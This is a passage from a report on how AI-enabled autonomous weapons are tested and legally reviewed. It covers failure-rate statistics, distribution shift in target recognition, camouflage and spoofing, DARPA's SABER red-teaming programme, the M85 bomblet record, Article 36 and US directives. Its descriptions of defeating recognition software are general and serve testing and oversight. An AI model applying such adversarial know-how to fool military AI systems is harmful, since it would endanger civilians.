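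Multiplying failure rates is most dangerous when engineers do it for safeguards. Suppose the classifier mistakes a tractor for a carrier once in 100 encounters, and a heat-sensor check misses such a mistake once in 100. Multiplying the two gives one wrong strike in 10,000 encounters. But suppose both failures happen only in thick dust, which is present in a tenth of encounters, and each occurs in one dusty encounter in ten. Each component still fails once in 100 encounters on average, so testing them separately gives the same results as before. Together they let through one wrong strike in 1,000 encounters, ten times as many as the multiplication predicts. To discover this, testers must run both components on the same encounters and count how often they fail together.

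The product of 89% also covers only attacks on carriers. Fuse failures lower it, but if the munition has dived at a tractor, a fuse failure may save the driver and leave an unexploded warhead in the field. Engineers should therefore analyze separately how the components contribute to each kind of harm.

### Component tests, live trials and operational tests

The three main kinds of trial differ in cost by several orders of magnitude. The table gives rough figures for a weapon like the munition.

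| Kind of trial | Cost of each trial | Likely number | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test, such as running the classifier on recorded images | Very low once the images exist | Thousands to millions | Low error rates for each type of object | Faults that appear only when components work together |
| Live trial of the complete weapon on a range | High, especially if the weapon destroys itself | Tens to hundreds | Whether the weapon finds, hits and breaks off as designed | Rare failures, and mistakes by ordinary crews |
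| Operational test, with ordinary crews on realistic missions | Highest, since it also needs troops, opposing forces and a large range | A few to dozens | Whether crews can prepare, understand and stop the weapon | Almost anything that happens less than once in ten missions |

Component tests are the only affordable way to reach the thousands of encounters that the limit for civilian vehicles requires, but they cannot replace flights. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) argues from experience with autonomous cars that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden kinds of failure, and that relying only on simulation for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. A live trial can reveal a fault that nobody thought to cover in the image library, though a few dozen flights are too few to measure how common it is.

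A successful demonstration of the whole weapon is also weak evidence of how often it will fail. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the scale the US military uses to rate the maturity of new technology. A prototype can advance on this scale by working in an operational setting, so an AI system could reach a high level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose a criterion of "justified confidence", under which decision-makers ask whether the evidence supports trusting the system at an acceptable level of risk. Meeting this criterion may take thousands of simulated flights or test cases, and they accept that this will delay fielding.

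Operational tests produce the fewest trials but cover things the other two leave out. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it performs as expected. They must also evaluate whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. If crews take 20 seconds to realise that they should order the munition to break off, even a perfect response to that order is of little use.

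A sensible programme would therefore assign each limit to the cheapest trial that can test it properly. Testing whether the munition strikes carriers and lands accurately requires live warheads or inert copies, but only 14 and 59 clean results respectively. The 299 tests of the order to break off can use reusable aircraft that carry the munition's sensors and software and pull up before impact. Testing how the software handles civilian vehicles requires a large image library, with enough flights over real roads to check that the software makes the same errors in the air as in the laboratory.

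### American guidance on how to choose the trials

None of these numbers helps if the trials cover the wrong conditions. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems notes that repeating the same test gives some information about variability but does not show how the system performs across its uses. Combinations of weather, terrain, background traffic and enemy action could easily number in the billions or trillions, so testers have to sample them. The department's companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems more generally.

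The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for varying several conditions at once to get as much information as possible from each trial. Suppose the team tests the munition in all 16 combinations of two kinds of light, two levels of dust, two densities of traffic and two seasons. If it spreads 304 trials evenly and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for the overall mixture is about 1%. Each combination gets only 19 trials, so the bound for any one of them is about 15%. A statistical model can lower that bound by assuming, for example, that dust has a similar effect in both seasons, but the lower figure is valid only if the assumption holds. A commander planning an attack in a dusty autumn needs to know which of these figures the test report gives.

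The guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. If officials agree to count previous trials and simulations as 200 flights without a failure, the team needs only about 100 more such flights to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. This may be the only practical approach for a costly weapon, but most of the confidence then comes from the value officials assigned to the earlier evidence rather than from the new flights. Whoever approves the weapon should see the result with and without that evidence.

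For weapons still in development, the guidebook suggests plotting failures over time and fitting a curve to predict when performance will be good enough. It cautions that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment and that simple ones may not suit complex systems. A falling failure rate is a good reason to continue a programme, but the predicted rate has not been measured on the version that a force will field.

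DOT&E supports much of this statistical approach. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) commits the office to designed experiments and rigorous statistical analysis, partly to combine data from several independent test events, and describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible". The office also plans to use more data from contractors' own tests and from early operational use, and to overhaul its policies and manuals. Pooling data could supply many of the trials that small programmes lack. But contractors' trials are the most likely to involve earlier versions and software tuned to the test, so counting them could make the bound look tighter than it is.

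DoD Manual 5000.101 does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, because procedures for testing them operationally are not yet mature. The manual would therefore not have covered a weapon controlled by a model such as Claude. For the systems it does cover, it tells testers to define what counts as an adequate test, for instance by measuring how closely the test data resemble the operational environment.

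Applying this guidance takes people with statistical training, and DOT&E has lost many of its staff. From May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for acquiring weapons. The office's full oversight list in 2025 contained 173 programmes, according to Legis1. Outsiders may also find it harder to check the office's work. The Pentagon removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports and oversight lists from its website, citing operational security, according to POGO, an American watchdog group. The documents were still there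 on 17 August 2026.

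## Testing robustness to changed conditions and enemy action

Even after 299 trials without a failure on dry farm roads in July, nobody knows how the munition will perform over November mud or against carriers the enemy has hidden under straw. Researchers call a difference between the conditions in which software is trained or tested and those in which it is used *distribution shift*. Recent experiments show that it can make an excellent recognition program nearly useless.

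### Why a good score may not carry over

Some of the clearest evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested SAR recognition programs mainly on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Modern programs correctly identify about 99% of the vehicles in this set. But critics showed as early as 2004 that some methods scored well partly because the training and test images shared the same patches of ground.

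Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated that check with a modern neural network. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle was, and trained and tested the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A score of 99% therefore does not show whether a program has learned to recognise the vehicles or the ground around them.

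Shaya also used a newer set of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. A network trained on the two simplest scenes identified 96.8% of new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from the other three. When Shaya blanked out the background in training and testing, accuracy on the other three scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. A network that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and identified only 16.8% of images from the other three scenes.

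Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in training. With a fixed amount of training data, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes.

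In another experiment, the network was trained on images of 30 types of vehicle from the test angle and of ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified just 9% of the test images of those ten types and mislabeled nearly 90% as one of the other 30. The network had to choose one of the 40 names because it had no "unknown" option. Recognition software built the same way would label a new model of tractor as one of the vehicles it was trained on, possibly a troop carrier.

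These research networks had modest training data, and a military programme might do better. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes how a programme could fail even with plenty of data. If engineers train software on data from many regions but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, they may fit it to Europe, and it could then perform worse elsewhere, even in regions covered by its training data. Public research often does not examine such problems. *SULAND v2* (2026) found few studies that test landmine detectors on unfamiliar soil, light or locations, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that widely used image sets for tracking drones show only clear weather.

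### Varying one condition at a time

A robustness programme starts with a list of what could differ from the original trials. For the munition, the list might look like this.

| What changes | Example on the farm road | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and season | Wet mud instead of dry gravel | Fly over districts that the developer has never photographed |
| Weather and light | Dust, or a low sun facing the camera | Fly at several measured levels of each |
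| Sensor wear | A scratched lens after a year in storage | Fit old or deliberately worn cameras |
| Unfamiliar vehicles | A tractor that went on sale after the training | Bring in vehicles the developer has not seen |
| Enemy action | Camouflage, decoys, jamming, false position signals | Give a separate team the job of defeating the weapon |
| Other systems | Smoke from another munition's strike, or jamming by friendly forces | Fly four munitions together near other equipment in use |

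Testers then change one item at a time, in steps. The civilian benchmark ImageNet-C established the practice of testing image recognition on photographs with graded distortions. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) later applied it to software that searches drone photographs for missing people. They simulated nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and dusk, at three strengths each, and ran three detectors on two sets of photographs. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clear images and left it unchanged, because a team in the field could not readjust it during a mission.

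The table shows the share of people each detector found in one set of photographs as the light fell.

| Light reaching the camera | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 33% | 42% | 26% | 18% |
| 13% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three detectors perform almost equally well in full light, so a buyer could not tell from clear-weather scores which one works best at dusk. The lowest light level tested is still only a dim dusk. Since the detectors lose more than half of the people between full light and a third of it, testers would need to add steps in that range to find where performance drops sharply. They could then set the munition's minimum light level safely above that point.

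Heavy simulated rain, by contrast, lowered YOLOv11's score by only 4 percentage points on the same photographs. On the other set, the detector missed nearly everyone in heavy rain, probably because the simulated streaks were much larger relative to the people. A result for one camera and height may therefore not hold for another. YOLOv11 also found 39% of people in heavy smoke but only 6% in heavy dust, although both reduced image contrast by almost the same amount. A condition of use such as "visibility of at least 2 km" may be too crude if it doesn't specify what is reducing the visibility.

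Glare instead raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, and for an armed munition each false alarm could be a wrong strike. Missed detections can also be dangerous. The detectors mostly failed by marking nobody, so an operator could not tell an empty field from one where the software had missed everyone. If a weapon is supposed to hold fire when it detects people near the target, this kind of failure would let the strike go ahead.

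### Combinations, and what they cost to test

Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied their conditions one at a time and acknowledge that a real flood at night would combine several. Testing each condition separately cannot predict their combined effect. Dust might reduce the performance of the munition's camera by 10 percentage points and a low sun by another 7, but sunlight shining through dust could white out the image and reduce performance by 50.

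Suppose the team wants to cover four weather types (clear, rain, dust and snow), three terrains (farmland, desert and the edge of a town), and both day and night. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1% in every cell, the team would need 299 trials without a failure in each, or 7,176 in total. If it adds three settings for enemy interference, two camera conditions (new and worn) and two traffic levels (light and heavy), it has 288 cells and needs 86,112 trials.

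The team can reduce this burden by looking for large increases in failure before it measures small failure rates. If the munition fails 30% of the time in one cell, ten trials there have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. Ten trials in each of the 24 cells, or 240 in all, would therefore expose most of the severe weaknesses, but they could easily miss a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%.

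Designed experiments reduce the number of combinations a team has to test. With the six conditions above, 12 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings at least once, such as snow with jamming or night with a worn camera. Testing these 12 should reveal problems caused by any two settings together, provided the team runs enough trials of each combination. It could miss a problem that occurs only when three settings combine, such as dust at night with a worn camera.

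Approving the munition for fewer conditions reduces the number of trials the most. If officials allow it only over farmland, by day and without snow, three of the 24 cells remain, and they need 299 trials each, or 897 in all. The other 21 cells still need testing because the weather can change during a two-hour flight, but there the munition only has to recognise that it should stop. Supporting a claim that it does so at least 95% of the time takes 59 trials without a failure in each cell, or 1,239 in all. The total of 2,136 is less than a third of the original number. However, each cell that officials exclude becomes a limit that commanders have to observe.

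### When simulated results count

A simulator can supply thousands of encounters with tractors in dust at little cost, but the results are useful only if the weapon fails in the simulator where it would fail in reality. States' argument over the word "realistic" was partly about this. *SimD3* (2026) shows how much the choice of test images can matter. The same drone-detection software scored 0.885 out of 1 on a mixture of simulated and real images but 0.645 on real images alone. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a related problem with radar: programs trained on simulated images recognise real ones poorly. It attributes this at least partly to simplifications in the simulators and proposes a way to measure the gap.

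An improvement in simulation may also disappear in reality. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained the detector YOLOv11 on artificially darkened photographs. On photographs darkened further than any used in training, it found 19% of the people, up from none before retraining. On 300 real night photographs, it found 4 of 759 people, up from 2. Those photographs showed lit city streets, so the unfamiliar scenes probably explain part of the failure. The same retraining made another detector noticeably worse in 17 of 24 other conditions, which is a reason to repeat the whole test programme after fixing a single weakness.

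Before a team counts simulated trials as evidence, it should therefore do the following:

- Fly a sample of the simulated encounters for real and compare them one by one. If the simulator and the real flights each produce 5 failures in 100, but in different encounters, the matching totals are a coincidence.
- Include encounters in which the weapon really fails. Agreement on easy flights does not show that the simulator can reveal failures.
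- Write down the simulator's predictions before some of the flights, so that engineers cannot adjust it afterwards to fit.
- Use the simulator only for the range of conditions in which these checks succeeded, and report simulated and real results separately.

These checks require real flights and places to conduct them. Cummings warns against relying on simulation alone and wants governments to invest in physical test ranges for AI and jointly develop standard evaluation methods.

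### Disguise, jamming and deception

Unlike fog, an enemy can adapt to a weapon, and one who finds a disguise that defeats its recognition software can put that disguise on every vehicle. When testing against enemy action, testers should therefore record not only the failure rate but also what defeated the weapon and how much time, equipment and inside knowledge it took.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on 24 photographs of each of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles covered with foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The detector did much worse on these than on vehicles without camouflage.

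The researchers then used image-generation software to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. This raised a standard detection score, which has a maximum of 100, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The gain was only 4.4 points for multispectral camouflage, even after they had adjusted the image generator using real examples. These gains are more convincing than an improvement in simulation because the test photographs were real. But most were close-ups taken from the ground in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work for a munition looking down from the air. The method also depends on somebody anticipating the type of camouflage.

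An enemy could use false position signals to lead the munition away from its approved stretch of road without attacking its recognition software or affecting its camera. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is addressing this wider problem in a programme called SABER, which is building a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, as an example for others to follow. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have concentrated too much on the AI model. An attacker could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

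SABER's plan calls for nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, then the same with drones. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year contract that includes taking part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published results yet. According to the agency, researchers have tried most attacks in "relatively pristine" settings and have not demonstrated them in operational ones, so the risks to systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Those risks may be smaller than tests in the laboratory suggest, because an attack that works there may fail in rain and mud, or larger, because an enemy may combine methods that laboratories have studied only separately.

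The war in Ukraine provides better evidence of how quickly conditions change than of how often recognition software fails. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) reports that experience there shows rapid software updates can influence battlefield outcomes within months. A robustness test may therefore be out of date a few months after it is completed. The paper also associates AI-assisted navigation with substantially more effective drone missions, but reaching the right area is a different task from recognising the right target. Russia has widely used the Lancet, which reportedly has some AI-based targeting, in Ukraine, but wide use does not show how often a weapon strikes the wrong object.

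### Whether the weapon notices and stops

If dust rises beyond the permitted level during a search, the munition should detect this and disarm itself. The recognition software is unreliable at detecting when conditions exceed its limits, since the programs described above failed by marking nothing or by naming the wrong vehicle. A separate measurement is often better. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an aircraft can measure the surrounding light directly. Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with the angles in the reference images and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon may have no analyst available, in which case it would have to hold fire.

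However, no simple instrument can detect a trailer of an unfamiliar shape or a good decoy. Protection against these depends on the recognition software and on what the commander knows about the area.

Testers should also count unnecessary stops. If the munition would otherwise succeed on 89% of flights in which a carrier passes, and its monitor wrongly ends one in ten of those successful flights, the success rate falls to about 80%, the required minimum. The developer then has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. A report that gives only the success rate on carriers would make that change look like an improvement.

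Stopping can also cause trouble. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. The number of sudden failures appears to have overwhelmed the remote staff who help the cars. Jamming could likewise make dozens of munitions abandon their searches at once. A test programme should therefore include a mass stop, to find out where the munitions come down and whether the operators can cope.

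Cummings expects AI-enabled weapons to share self-driving cars' hidden kinds of failure, poor handling of uncertainty and failures of planning. She considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons because it can behave inconsistently and cannot reliably check its own work. According to Carchidi, she contrasts drones, which had 30 years of military research and development, with generative AI, which had none. She calls for rigorous testing and governance of AI-enabled weapons rather than an outright ban. The comparison with cars probably understates the difficulty, because a self-driving taxi rarely meets anyone trying to make it fail and, unlike an airborne weapon, can usually stop safely.

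### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

Independent investigators can seldom count a weapon's failures after a war and compare them with its test results, but they did so for the M85, an Israeli bomblet that an artillery shell scatters in groups of 49. The M85 contains no software and does not select targets. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill civilians long afterwards, so the manufacturer added a self-destruct device to set off any bomblet whose main fuze fails on impact. Several manufacturers and governments claimed failure rates below 1% or 2% for bomblets of this kind.

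*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study for Norwegian People's Aid, compared such claims with what clearance teams found after the 2006 war in Lebanon.

| Source of the figure | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption of British commanders in Iraq, 2003 | – | – | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trials, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| First site in Lebanon | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
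| Second site in Lebanon | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Third site in Lebanon | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The failure rates at the three sites were roughly ten times the rate in the trials, even though the investigators left out bomblets from shells that had not opened properly. The investigators learned of the sites through reports of unexploded bomblets, so their sample could not include strikes that left none. For that reason, the study gives no average for the whole war.

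Selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If bomblets failed independently at the Norwegian rate, fewer than one shell in 50,000 would leave six or more duds. Bomblets from the same shell share some causes of failure, so such clusters are more common than this, but the other two sites show similar rates over several shells.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The Norwegian trials took place on hard gravel, which favours the impact fuze, but the ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, though the investigators doubted that age made much difference. They found that a stronger firing charge raised the failure rate in the trials from 0.92% to 1.47%, because it made the shell spin faster and put more stress on the bomblets. They also mentioned the mistakes gun crews make under pressure.

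The trials had barely tested the self-destruct device. Because the main fuze worked so well on gravel, the device came into play only 35 times in 9,408 drops, and it failed nine of those times. The other 95 duds were bomblets that had not armed properly. The fuze and the self-destruct device depended on the same arming sequence, so neither could work.

Norwegian People's Aid republished the study unchanged after Lithuania left the treaty that bans cluster munitions. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), it maintains that no newer model alters the study's conclusions. The organisation campaigns against these weapons, but one of the study's authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the study gives its counts for each site.

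The tenfold gap is no basis for predicting how much worse an autonomous weapon would perform in war. Mechanical fuzes often fail one at a time, from damage or wear, whereas recognition software may work well for months and then fail in every copy when the surroundings change. A dud also poses a different danger from a mistaken strike on a tractor. The neglected backup is a closer parallel to the autonomous weapon. If the munition flew 9,000 trials in mostly clear weather and met thick dust on only 35, those 35 would be the only evidence of whether it stops when it should in such dust.

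## Legal review, approval for fielding and review after changes

The official who decides whether to field an autonomous weapon has usually not attended the trials and relies on a file that others compiled. The file should therefore show what the testers did not try as clearly as what they found. A single failure rate for the M85, for example, would not have shown how little the trials had tested its self-destruct device. The lawyers who conduct the legal review need most of the same information.

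### What the file should contain

A summary of the file for the munition on the farm road might read as follows. The figures are invented, and the upper confidence bounds are at 95%.

| Part of the file | Entry for the munition |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Recognition software 4.2 with camera model B, frozen before the trials |
| Conditions of use | Two models of tracked carrier, farm roads, daylight, no snow, two hours, 5 km of road |
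| Order to break off | 1 failure in 473 trials, so a failure rate of at most 1% |
| Tractors without trailers | 0 of 2,995 treated as targets, so a rate of at most 0.1% |
| Tractors with trailers | 2 of 1,500 treated as targets, so a rate of at most 0.42% |
| Known failures | Both errors involved the same design of high-sided trailer |
| Untested conditions | Decoys, and cameras stored for more than two years |
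| Independent assessment | Testers outside the programme accept the counts but doubt that the simulated dust is realistic |
| Proposed restriction | No use where farmers are moving trailers |

The observed rate for tractors with trailers, 0.13%, is just above the required limit of 1 in 1,000, but the upper bound is about four times the limit. At that rate, the chance of a wrong strike on a road with 40 such tractors and no carriers would be about 15%. The official could order more trials or send the software back for repair. Repair may be the better choice because both errors appear to have the same cause.

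Accepting the proposed restriction is quicker, but it protects civilians only if commanders in the field can tell when trailers are on the road. A ban on use during the harvest would be easier to follow, though it might rule out the weeks when the force most wants the weapon.

The manager of the programme, whose career may depend on approval, should have no authority over the independent testers. If the testers disagree with the programme's conclusions, their objection should reach the official in their own words. The approval itself should be as specific as the requirement:

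> I approve software version 4.2 with camera model B for fielding until 30 June, within the listed conditions of use. Commanders shall not use it during the harvest. Any change to the software or camera suspends this approval until the testing office confirms in writing that the test results still apply.

### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies from the "study" of a new weapon to its adoption. Reviewers normally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering or severe environmental damage, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so a rifle is not unlawful merely because a soldier could aim it at a civilian.

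A legal reviewer can tell from a design document alone that a laser built to blind people is unlawful. To judge whether a commander could direct the munition at troop carriers on a farm road, the reviewer also needs to know where the force expects to use it and how it performed in similar conditions. If the only test results come from a desert, the reviewer can clear the munition for deserts or ask for more trials, but has no basis for clearing it for farmland.

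Because the article covers "some or all circumstances", reviewers can approve a weapon with limits as well as approve or refuse it outright. If the munition separates carriers from civilian vehicles well throughout its expected uses, the lawyers can approve it. If it does so only on roads without trailers, they can approve it for those roads alone. If it picks out carriers no better than chance wherever the force intends to send it, they should refuse.

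Lawyers disagree about how far a weapons review should consider the rules on attacks. With a rifle, the reviewer can leave distinction and proportionality largely to the soldier who fires it. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the user's last decision, so a review confined to the weapon's inherent nature could approve one that no commander could lawfully use in the planned conditions. But proportionality depends on the value of a target on a particular day, which no reviewer can know. A reasonable compromise is to check whether the weapon's test results would give a commander enough information to judge proportionality.

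Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, write that Article 36 reviews typically come late in an acquisition, when there is little chance to change the design. By then a government may have spent a great deal, and a lawyer's request for a transmitted log or a different safety mechanism would mean an expensive redesign. Roberson and colleagues propose starting the review during early design and describe how an Australian company did so with Athena AI, a tool that warns operators about people and objects they may not target. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

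The case shows that early legal work is practical, but it is weak evidence that such work makes a system safer. One author works for the company, the article gives no error rates, and Athena AI advises people instead of selecting targets itself. An early review can identify what the trials must establish, but it takes place before anyone has test data, so lawyers have to review the system again once the results are in.

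### The American directive

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but its policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. Its main rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Together, the checks and tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stay within the commander's limits on time and area. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing.

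These requirements date from the first version of the directive, in 2012. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. If jamming cuts the radio link to a munition in flight, its commander has only indirect control, which depends on the tests and reviews done beforehand.

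Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the weapon meets the requirements. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones and supervised defences, such as a ship's gun used against missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but it imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

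"Sufficient confidence" is not defined numerically, so two careful panels could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. The exemptions also give programme managers a reason to describe their weapon as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. For a weapon sold with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, like the Mini Harpy, it is sensible to review the most autonomous mode a user could select.

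The 2023 version may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. An opinion piece from the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, treated the update as still to come. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest one the Pentagon has published.

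NSPM-11 calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors advanced. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and defines both words much as this report does, but it sets no threshold for either. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and those methods could eventually supply some of the missing detail.

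Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, he warned that a rushed update that cut back testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. American forces could also lose their bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an incident there, and he argued that this gives an enemy a motive to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He gives no evidence that any enemy has tried. Still, weak testing could harm the armed forces themselves, so they have an interest in safety as well as speed.

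The reviewing officials also depend on testers, and the Pentagon has fewer of them since Hegseth cut the operational testing office to 30 civilian staff. In a May 2025 memorandum, he described some of the office's functions as redundant and non-essential, said they slowed weapons delivery, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately. Even if some of the work was duplicated elsewhere, the office's independence from the programmes it assesses is hard to replace. With fewer independent testers, the entry for "independent assessment" in the file is more likely to be based on the developer's own data.

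### What Senate bill S.4697 would change

The Pentagon can rewrite or cancel its directive without congressional approval. A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697), would put much of the directive into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill three days after NSPM-11.

| Subject | 2023 directive | S.4697 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The same three officials |
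| Urgent military need | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review | No waiver |
| Supervised defences | Exempt from senior review | Not exempt if they cover densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure |
| Incidents | No central record | The operational testing office keeps a central record of failures and unintended behaviour |
| Weapons already in use that do not comply | No general duty to stop | The Pentagon must stop using them and send Congress a plan |

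The bill's testing requirements would apply whatever route a programme takes through the acquisition system. This matters because the testing office oversees only a small share of the programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes. But the bill would give the office new work without restoring its staff.

The text has two other weaknesses. It covers weapons that use artificial intelligence, so a simple radar-hunting munition might fall outside it, even though the user of such a munition has the same difficulty foreseeing what it will strike. It also requires the Pentagon to "immediately cease all use" of a non-compliant weapon, yet allows the accompanying plan to include a justification for continuing to use it. A court or a future defence secretary could read this as either forbidding or permitting continued use.

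The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Other proposals overlap with it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has approved rules that would require fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require planning and oversight, and would also make it policy to maximise military uses of autonomy as far as practicable.

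### Other states, and how little they publish

Britain has published a description of its Article 36 reviews, which military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out. In 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI systems from planning to retirement. It makes senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and requires more senior approval for projects with greater ethical risks. Because JSP 936 covers systems that use AI, while the American directive covers autonomous weapons, an autonomous weapon with simple software could need senior review in the United States but fall outside JSP 936 in Britain. The British Article 36 review would still apply. Australia described its review process in a paper for the GGE in 2018.

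These documents explain how a review should work, but outsiders can rarely find out how one went. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that when the Pentagon updated its directive that year, officials repeatedly declined to discuss any specific weapon in connection with the reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the senior reviews stop bad weapons or approve everything.

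Some of this secrecy is justified because a list of untested conditions would show an enemy where to attack. That does not justify withholding the number of reviews, or how many ended in refusal or restrictions. Congress has begun to ask for more disclosure. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises an enacted provision on the notification of waivers under the directive. The provision also adds legal reviews to an earlier law on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

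### Changes that reopen approval

An approval rests on results for one version of the weapon in particular conditions, and either can change.

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | What to do before further use |
|---|---|---|
| New radio software | Response to the order to break off | Repeat those trials, and confirm that recognition is unaffected |
| Retraining on new pictures | Every recognition figure | Test on images the developer has not seen, then fly a sample |
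| New camera | Recognition, especially in poor light | Fly with the new camera, because the stored images came from the old one |
| Wheeled carriers added as targets | The false-positive rate for lorries | Set new limits, run new trials and repeat the legal review |
| New theatre | Anything that depends on terrain or civilian traffic | Test in similar conditions, and repeat the legal review if the expected use differs |
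| New enemy decoy | The robustness results | Test against the decoy, and restrict use in the meantime |

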